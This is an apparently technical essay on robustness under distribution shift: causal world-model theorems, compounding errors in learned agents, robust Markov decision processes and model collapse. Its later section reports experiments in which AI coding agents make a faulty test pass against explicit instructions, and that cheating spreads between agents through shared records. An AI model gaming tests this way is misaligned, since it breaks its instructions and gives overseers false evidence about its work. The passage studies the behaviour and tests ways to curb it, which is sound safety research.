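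Richens and Everitt's agent also has an advantage over a DRO model because it is told which intervention has occurred and can choose a different policy for each one. Suppose a lender's agent is told that X2 has shifted by 2. If the noise is Gaussian, the true chain X1 → Y → X2 and the reversed chain X2 → Y → X1 fit the old records equally well. An agent using the true chain subtracts the shift and predicts (X1 + X2 − 2)/2, which keeps its error at ½. An agent using the reversed chain treats the higher balance as a cause of more financial trouble, so it keeps the old formula and its error rises to 1.5.

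The table extends the comparison to shifts of the other variables and adds two fixed predictors, which ignore the announcement.

| Announced shift | Agent with correct graph | Agent with reversed graph | X1 alone | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 by 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Y by 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 6 |
| X2 by 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The lowest possible error is 0.5 in every row, so each entry's regret is its value minus 0.5. Only the agent with the correct graph has zero regret throughout. An observer could also identify the graph an agent relies on from its predictions alone, by announcing a shift of X2 and checking whether they fall by 1. Richens and Everitt's proof turns this kind of test into a general method.

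### The theorem and its assumptions

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also contains the agent's decision and utility. For the lender, the decision is the predicted risk, and arrows into it come from the variables the agent can see. The diagram must include all common causes, but the agent need not observe them. The theorem assumes that each environment variable has finitely many possible values. The worked model does not meet this assumption, so it only illustrates the theorem.

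The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that depends on no other variable. Hard and shift interventions are both local. Other soft interventions may make sense only for some graphs. For example, an intervention can't make Y depend on X2 if Y already causes X2, because that would create a cycle. Local interventions avoid this problem. The theorem also allows mixtures, which apply one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

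The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- **Unmediated decision.** The agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that influences its utility.
- **Domain dependence.** The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so no single policy is always optimal.

Under these assumptions, an agent's optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and expected utility depends only on the outcome's mean.

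### How switches in the decision reveal the model

The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a numerical example that also works for lending. Suppose 70% of borrowers repay if they keep their jobs, and 90% default if they lose them. The agent predicts repayment or default and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. An observer knows the variables and the scoring rule, but not these percentages.

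1. The observer tells the agent that an intervention has kept everyone in work. The agent predicts repayment.
2. The observer picks another intervention under which the opposite prediction is clearly best, in this case making everyone default.
3. The observer announces mixtures of the two, with probability q of the first. The chance of repayment is then 0.7q, so the agent switches its prediction where 0.7q = ½, at q = 5/7.
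4. From the switch alone, the observer calculates the repayment rate as 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7.

Repeating the procedure with everyone out of work and universal repayment as the contrasting intervention gives a switch at q = 5/9 and a default rate of 90%. Fixing people's job status therefore changes the default rate from 30% to 90%, which shows that job loss causes default. If default caused job loss instead, fixing job status would leave the default rate unchanged.

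For longer causal chains, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works upstream. At each step, the observer uses the probabilities already recovered to solve for one unknown. The method even recovers causal relations between variables that the agent never observes.

### Imperfect agents and the converse

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents with regret of at most δ under every intervention. Such an agent may switch too early or too late. In the lending example, the two predictions differ in expected score by |1 − 1.4q|, so the agent can switch at any q where this difference is at most δ. The observer's estimate of the repayment rate then lies between 0.7/(1 + δ) and 0.7/(1 − δ), which is 0.64 to 0.78 for δ = 0.1. For small δ, the largest error is about 0.7δ.

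Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows linearly with regret when regret is small. To test for an arrow, the observer sets the possible cause to different values and compares the estimated probabilities of the effect. If the causal relation is weak, the error ranges of these estimates may overlap, and the observer then leaves the arrow out. The recovered graph can therefore lack weak arrows but never contains a false one.

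They tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents, which chose at random whenever both decisions met the regret bound. The experiment therefore supports the recovery method but does not show that trained agents achieve low regret under interventions.

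The converse theorem is that a causal model is also sufficient for robust behaviour. An agent with the correct model of all relevant variables can calculate the optimal policy under any soft intervention and for any utility that depends on those variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows linearly with the error. An agent that learns a causal model for one purpose could therefore use it for many others.

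### Could training on a ball supply the model?

A plain Wasserstein ball cannot supply the missing causal knowledge. Training uses a distribution and a ground cost, and with Gaussian noise the distribution is the same for both directions of the chain. The trained predictor is therefore the same whichever graph is true, unless the modeller builds causal knowledge into the ground cost. The predictor also has no input for the announced intervention, so it cannot respond differently to a shift of X2 than to a shift of Y.

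The lender could give each intervention its own ball, centred on the distribution that the intervention produces. But the lender would need the causal model to calculate those centres in advance.

New data can supply the knowledge instead. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new domains involves a hidden causal discovery problem, which unlabelled data can sometimes solve. In the worked model, shifting X2 by 2 leaves the average of X1 at zero, whereas under the reversed chain it would raise that average by ⅔. The lender could therefore work out the causal direction from new applicants' features before anyone defaults. With enough labelled data from every domain, it could refit its predictor for each one and have low regret everywhere. Together, the refitted predictors would encode a causal model, although the lender had none before the shifts.

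The theorem also assumes robustness to interventions on all environment variables, including hidden ones, which is much more than most applications need. An agent that faces only announced shifts of X2 can adjust correctly if it knows the old regression and that X2 does not affect Y. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires less causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much is required.

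### Does the agent have a world model?

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, welcomes the theorem but disputes its interpretation. Its author thinks that saying an agent has a world model is a claim about the agent's internal structure, whereas the theorem shows only that an observer can reconstruct a model from the agent's behaviour. The author compares this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising a utility function, whether or not they represent one internally.

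The author also objects that the agent learns about interventions from outside the world, whereas real agents have to detect them with their senses. The proof sometimes hides inputs from the agent and counts this as a local intervention. The author thinks this is a different kind of change, because it alters what the decision can depend on rather than the value of any variable.

The objection about internal structure also applies to *General agents contain world models* (2025). Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show how an agent uses its model. They study agents that pursue many goals in one fixed, fully observed environment. A world model here means the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

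The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose each phone call by a debt-collection agent has a 30% chance of producing a payment. For each value of k, the agent must bet either that at most k of its next 50 calls will succeed or that more than k will. A good agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 14 and on "at most k" from k = 15. The switch at 15 out of 50 calls reveals a success rate of about 30%.

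For goals with up to n steps, suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true transition probability is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.10 for n = 50 and 0.05 for n = 200. Agents that optimise only for the next step need no such model, because they can act optimally without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

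This kind of model is not enough for robustness to interventions. If two variables change together at each step, the transition probabilities usually do not reveal which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that a uniform failure rate is unrealistic. They prove that any suboptimal deterministic policy based only on the current state and goal exceeds any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. In the example above, their error bound for n = 50 is about 0.04, less than half the earlier bound. But their certification algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can check what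 an agent has learned but can't be used to discover an unknown environment.

Good average performance may be enough to imply that an agent has learned a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues' agents failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a bound for average regret that also covers agents that act at random. If an agent chooses between bets with 70% and 30% chances of success, and its success rate is at least 90% of the best possible rate, it can choose the worse bet at most 17.5% of the time. Nayebi stresses that such results cannot show that an agent must represent distinctions that its goals never test.

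### Agents that must detect the shift

Several later papers drop the assumption that the agent knows its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers a single policy that has to infer the environment from experience. It proves that if two environments require different actions in the same observed state, a policy close to optimal in both must have different memories in each when it reaches that state.

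For example, if one credit bureau overstates balances by 2 and another does not, the correct predictions for identical records differ by 1. An agent that isn't told which bureau it has must remember something that distinguishes them, such as the outcomes of earlier borrowers with similar records. Suppose near-optimal policies always reach the state in question, the right action there is better by 1, and the agent is within 0.1 of optimal. Ignoring discounting of future rewards, the probability of some event in memory must then differ by at least 0.8 between the two environments.

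This conclusion is weaker than showing that the agent has a full causal model, because the memory may contain only enough to choose the right action. To recover the environment's dynamics, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory can predict the values of a rich set of additional goals. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (2026), obtain a predictive model of what the agent will observe, assuming that an observer can reset the environment and test the agent repeatedly.

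A causal model can also help an agent that does not know which shift has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes agents that assign probabilities to the possible interventions and current states, then use both to plan. These agents start with the causal model, so the paper does not show that robust behaviour requires one.

### Decisions that affect the environment

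The assumption of an unmediated decision excludes many of the agents for which robustness matters most. It fails for agents that shape their own data, such as a bank whose high risk estimate leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The Alignment Forum post calls the assumption "pretty major", while Richens and Everitt expect that it mainly simplifies their proofs.

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that the result can extend to decisions that affect the environment. They also find conditions under which one robust agent's behaviour is enough to calculate optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

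The workshop version of their proof requires optimal policies and assumes that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else causes them, and the probabilities of their values given those causes. In one example, an AI-controlled sprinkler tries to keep grass wet without wasting water. The observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass, and can then recover how often it rains each month.

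Similarly, the bank needs to know how the interest rates it sets affect default. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm can recover other parts of the causal model from the bank's behaviour, but it assumes this effect is already known.

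## Where the guarantee fails for learned agents

Developers may be able to bound the effect of an agent's decisions on its environment without knowing exactly how that effect arises. A Wasserstein certificate needs only a radius, which for a credit score comes from the sensitivity of the distribution map. The lender can rely on the certificate only if it knows this radius before deploying the score.

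The bound suits a score that a lender deploys once and does not change. A learned agent acts many times in a row, switches abruptly between actions, deals with people who learn its habits, and may read text that other agents wrote. Each of these violates a different assumption behind the radius.

### Errors that compound over steps

Suppose developers train an agent in a simulator. From any given state, the real distribution of the next state is within W1 distance d of the simulated one. The simulator also has a Lipschitz constant L, so two states lead to next states at most L times as far apart. Let w_t be the W1 distance between the real and simulated distributions of states after t steps. At the next step, the simulator stretches the existing gap by a factor of at most L, and its own inaccuracy adds at most d:

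w_{t+1} ≤ L·w_t + d.

Starting from no gap, the bound is d after one step, d + Ld after two and d + Ld + L²d after three. After T steps it is

w_T ≤ d(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or T·d if L is exactly 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this bound and show that L can be the Lipschitz constant of the simulator or of the real environment, whichever is smaller.

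| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5d | 10d | 15.9d |
| 50 | 9.95d | 50d | 1,164d |
| 100 | 10d | 100d | 137,796d |

When L is below 1, old deviations fade and the total never exceeds d/(1 − L), but when L is above 1, the earliest deviations contribute the most. The bound is exact for some linear, deterministic systems, such as a loan at 10% interest a month. A borrower who pays £1 too little every month owes £1,164 more after 50 months.

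Discounting later rewards helps if the discount factor γ is small enough that γL is below 1. If the reward also changes by at most K per unit of distance, the proof by Asadi and colleagues bounds the error in the total discounted reward by γKd/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)). With γ = 0.9 and K = 1, this is about 47d for L = 0.9 and 900d for L = 1.1. With γ = 0.95 and L = 1.1, γL exceeds 1 and the proof gives no finite bound.

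The theorem covers a fixed sequence of actions, but most agents react to what they observe, and this changes L. Suppose the next state is 0.9 times the current state plus 0.2 times the action. For fixed actions, L is 0.9. If the agent always chooses an action equal to the state, the next state is 1.1 times the current one, so L rises to 1.1 and the bound after 50 steps rises from 9.95d to 1,164d. The radius therefore depends on the policy that training produces, just as it depended on the chosen weights for a credit score.

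Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, has the same problem. A small mistake takes the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has no data and may make a larger mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth.

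The proof uses two possible systems, each stable if left alone and each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell the systems apart, so any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. An agent that knew the dynamics could avoid this.

In a simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors. Policies that generated actions with a diffusion model did better, and improved further when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. Doing nothing led to larger errors at first, but eventually to smaller errors than every learned policy, because the system was stable by itself.

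For discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, the error grows at most polynomially. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of the states the expert visits, and one mistake can make every later step wrong. Over 50 steps, it makes up to 12.75 mistakes on average. If it instead erred in 1% of the states it visits itself, the average would be 0.5.

The best-known repair aims at this second kind of accuracy. In DAgger, an algorithm by Stéphane Ross, Drew Bagnell and colleagues, developers run the agent's current policy, ask the expert what to do in the states it reached, add the answers to the training data and retrain. This measures the agent's mistakes in the states it reaches, but it requires running a flawed agent. That is a minor problem in a good simulator. If developers can only use the real environment, they learn the size of the deviation after deployment has begun. Simchowitz and colleagues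 prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent the exponential growth, without further interaction, if the expert keeps the system stable.

### Choices that jump

The sensitivity condition requires that a small change in parameters changes the data only a little. Many agents choose the highest-scoring action, which can violate this condition in a single step. Suppose a debt-collection agent either offers a payment plan or calls in the loan, and the outcomes differ by £1,000. If the plan's score is ahead by 0.001, lowering it by 0.002 reverses the decision and changes the outcome by £1,000, or £500,000 per unit of score. At an exact tie, an arbitrarily small change has the same effect, so the sensitivity is unbounded.

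Averaging over many borrowers can restore a finite sensitivity. If the score gaps vary enough that a change of 0.002 reverses the decision for at most 0.2% of borrowers, the average outcome moves by at most £2. This argument fails when an agent makes one choice that affects everybody, such as a new pricing rule.

Randomising the decision also smooths the jump. Suppose the agent offers the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/τ)), where the temperature τ controls the amount of randomness. This probability changes by at most 1/(4τ) per unit of the gap. With τ = 0.1, lowering the score by 0.002 changes the probability by at most 0.005, and the average outcome by at most £5. However, the agent sometimes takes the action it scores lower.

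Language models that sample each token from a probability distribution behave similarly, but small differences add up over a long text. If two versions of a model have a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, their outputs have a 39% chance of differing within 50 tokens and a 99% chance within 500.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, address a related difficulty by measuring the change in a model's predictions instead of its parameters. People react to a score, and know nothing of the weights inside the network that produced it. Two networks with very different weights can also give identical scores. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore treat the data distribution as a function of the predictor f, and require

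χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²,

where ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between the predictions on the original population. The χ² divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same values. Retraining then converges if √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1. Here γ is the curvature of the loss in the predictions, M is the largest gradient of the loss in the predictions, and C limits how much the average squared difference can shrink on the shifted data. The loss no longer has to be convex in the parameters, which it rarely is for neural networks.

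The repair gives up Wasserstein distance, and Mofakhami and colleagues show why with a counterexample. A predictor multiplies a feature x by k/ε, with k between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves everybody's feature to εk. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 15/4. Retraining on the new data therefore picks a k′ with k′·k = 15/4, and k alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. The data move only ε each time, but the predictor is so steep that its predictions change a lot. The χ² condition excludes this example because each deployment moves the data to a new value. For the same reason, it excludes gaming that produces new feature values, although covering such values was one of the advantages of a Wasserstein ball.

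Mofakhami and colleagues tested the method on public credit data with a small neural network. Applicants redrew their easily changed features at random with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk and lies between 0 and 1 − δ. The theorem for neural networks guarantees that retraining converges close to a stable model when δ exceeds about 0.67, and retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9. But at δ = 0.9, every applicant redraws with a probability between 0.9 and 1, so the predicted risk hardly affects anyone's behavior. The researchers measured loss and accuracy after each round, but not how far the data moved.

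Their condition still requires the data to respond smoothly to predictions. If a lender approves everyone below a predicted risk of 10%, a tiny change in that prediction can reverse the decision for an applicant near the threshold. Mofakhami and colleagues leave the data's sensitivity to decisions and actions for future work.

### Robust Markov decision processes

For agents that act in sequence, the standard robust model is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. The robust version replaces the transition probabilities with a set, and the agent maximises its worst-case reward over that set. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the Wasserstein version, with a ball around the estimated distribution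 of the next state for each state and action. The value V of a state s then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over P in the ball for (s, a) of { R(s, a) + γ·E_P[V(s′)] },

where R is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state.

Suppose a phone call leads a borrower to pay with probability 0.7. Paying is worth 10, not paying is worth 0, and the distance between the two outcomes is 1. With a W1 radius of 0.1, the worst case moves a probability of 0.1 from paying to not paying, and the value of the call drops from 7 to 6. Repeating this calculation backwards through the steps accounts for how errors compound in the total, so the developers need a radius for one step only.

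The recursion works because of a condition called rectangularity, under which an imagined opponent picks the worst distribution for each state separately. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) uses the time version, in which the opponent makes a new choice at every step. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without such a condition, even computing the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof shows that an efficient method for this calculation could also decide whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

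Rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the same unknown probability p governs two states, and the agent starts in either with equal chance. The opponent would do the most damage by setting p to 1 in one state and 0 in the other, but it has to pick a single value, so the agent can guarantee a reward of 0.25 by randomising in one of the states. A rectangular set would let the opponent choose p separately for each state, and the guarantee would fall to 0. A recession that affects all borrowers at once resembles the case with a single p, but a rectangular set models its effects as if they could be chosen separately.

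Some methods relax the limit on each state. The survey describes Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning, which limits only the average squared W2 distance over the states and actions the agent encounters. If that average is capped at 0.01, the next-state distribution can still shift by a W2 distance of 1 in a situation that makes up 1% of the agent's experience. This can leave rare but dangerous situations almost unprotected.

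Robust Markov decision processes include one way an agent influences its later inputs, because its actions help determine the next state. In *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022), the set of possible whole trajectories depends on the policy, but the set of possible next-state distributions depends only on the current state and action. An exercise by Grand-Clément shows that if developers estimate the set from data, the policy achieves at least its worst-case value with a probability no lower than the probability that the set contains the true transition probabilities. The exercise assumes that those true probabilities are constant.

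This assumption can fail when people find out an agent's policy. Suppose the debt-collection agent forgives any debt after three missed payments. At first, 70% of borrowers pay after a call, but once they find out about the policy, only 40% do. The state and action are the same, but the distribution has moved by 0.3, three times the radius of 0.1. The set would have covered a shift within that radius, but we can't tell from data collected before borrowers found out whether the shift will be that small.

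A radius of 0.3 would cover this reaction and reduce the guaranteed value of a call to 4, but the developers would have to choose it in advance. They could instead add what borrowers know to the state, so that the borrowers' reaction becomes an ordinary transition. This requires a causal model of how borrowers find out about the policy and respond to it. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangular robust problems are equivalent to certain two-player games. The opponent's only goal in those games is to reduce the agent's reward, whereas borrowers have their own interests.

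### Training on generated data

Language models influence their own future data when their output ends up in later training sets. Hardt cites work from 2024 by Ilia Shumailov, Sina Alemohammad and others, in which repeated training on generated text removed parts of the original distribution or degraded it in other ways, an effect now known as model collapse.

Sampling alone can produce such a loss. Suppose a phrase makes up 0.1% of real text, and each model learns phrase frequencies from 1,000 phrases that its predecessor generated. The phrase has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of being absent from the first generated sample. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and the phrase never returns without new real data.

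Other work from 2024, by Quentin Bertrand, Matthias Gerstgrasser and others, found that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the process. Hardt calculates how fast this happens if sampling error is negligible. Let P* be the distribution of the next token in real text for a given context, and P_t the prediction of the model after t rounds. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real, then

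P_{t+1} = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t, and so P_t − P* = λ^t(P_0 − P*).

With 10% real data, λ is 0.9 and 0.5% of the initial error remains after 50 rounds. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the W1 distance from P* shrinks by the same factor for any ground cost between tokens. For this kind of feedback, developers who know λ and the first model's distance from P* can calculate the radius for every later round in advance.

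The share of real data can even decline, as long as it declines slowly enough. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error tends to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error tends to half its initial value.

Keeping all the old data slows the correction of an error in the initial pool. Suppose the pool starts with one unit of data and each round adds another unit, 10% of it real. After 50 rounds, about 70% of the initial error remains, compared with 0.5% when each model trains only on new data. In the long run, each further halving of the error takes about 1,000 times as many total rounds. If the initial pool consists of real text, there is no such error, and a larger pool reduces sampling error.

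Hardt's analysis excludes the mechanism behind the lost phrase. When all the data come from the latest model, his formula predicts no change, because each model reproduces its predecessor perfectly. The analysis also takes P* as given. If people start to write like the models they use, the distribution of real text shifts too, and mixing in real text no longer pulls the model back to where it started. Hardt proves for a related setting that the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining when the environment drifts, provided the feedback stays below a fixed limit. The model then tracks the changing environment, so a ball around the original data may not contain it. These results concern exact distances, but they are theoretical, and Hardt reports no experiments with language models.

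### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents also influence each other without retraining, through shared files and messages. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

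With the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then let teams see a record of their members' earlier submissions, in which the system labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained.

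| Model | None in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

All the agents within a row had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, so a sensitivity bound based on parameters would allow no shift in behaviour. But if the ground distance between cheating and not cheating is 1, the behaviour of gpt-4.1 moved by a W1 distance of 0.77 after one accepted cheat. The distribution map of Perdomo and colleagues also does not depend on history, whereas here the data depended on what earlier agents had left in the record.

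Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or by about 40% a round. This puts the growth factor in the compounding bound above 1, although a share cannot grow at that rate for long. Cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

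Other experiments tested ways to stop the spread:

- **Rejection.** An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.
- **Warnings.** After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% if it labelled the cheat as accepted.
- **A fresh start.** When agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

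The last result suggests repairing the broken assumption by clearing the context between tasks. This removes most of the dependence on history, but also any useful information the context contained.

Not every model copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

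The experiments measured behaviour, not the distance between distributions of records or messages. The closest measurement was a probe of the internal activations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for having explicit permission to cheat, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw it unlabelled scored 0.35. These scores are positions along one internal direction, and their confidence intervals overlap.

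Evidence from outside controlled experiments is thinner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cases in which bad behaviour seemed to spread between agents, but cautions that those agents may already have been inclined to cheat. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about how agents interact at scale.

### When are two texts close?

Developers need a ground cost between texts to put a Wasserstein ball around the messages an agent reads. The same need arises in training. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that train language models on human preferences and guard against shifts in those preferences, in some cases with a Wasserstein ball around the data.

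The simplest way to measure the distance between two texts is to count edits, but Vaid's results show that this can predict a reader's response badly. Adding one line to the record, saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, cut copying from 96% to 68%. If each added line counts as a distance of 1, the cheating rate can change by at least 0.28 per unit of distance. A Lipschitz bound with that slope would place no limit on the cheating rate in a ball that allows four added lines, because 4 × 0.28 exceeds 1. Texts that are far apart can also amount to the same behaviour, as in the first experiment, where every agent who cheated wrote original code.

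Another option is to compare the words or their numerical representations while ignoring their order, but this makes "the bank sued the borrower" and "the borrower sued the bank" identical. The survey reports a similar flaw in methods that compare an agent's behaviour with an expert's as unordered collections of states. One remedy is to compare pairs of states a few steps apart, so that two situations count as close only if they also develop in similar ways.

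For text, the equivalent would be to treat two messages as close if readers act similarly after reading them. This distance would track the harm directly, but it would depend on the reader. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell by 42 percentage points for gpt-4.1, 29 for gpt-5.6-terra and 14 for gpt-5.6-luna. A distance fitted to gpt-5.6-luna would therefore put the record with the note and the record without it a third as far apart as one fitted to gpt-4.1. Developers would have to measure these responses by experiment for each model that will read the messages, and again when they replace a model.
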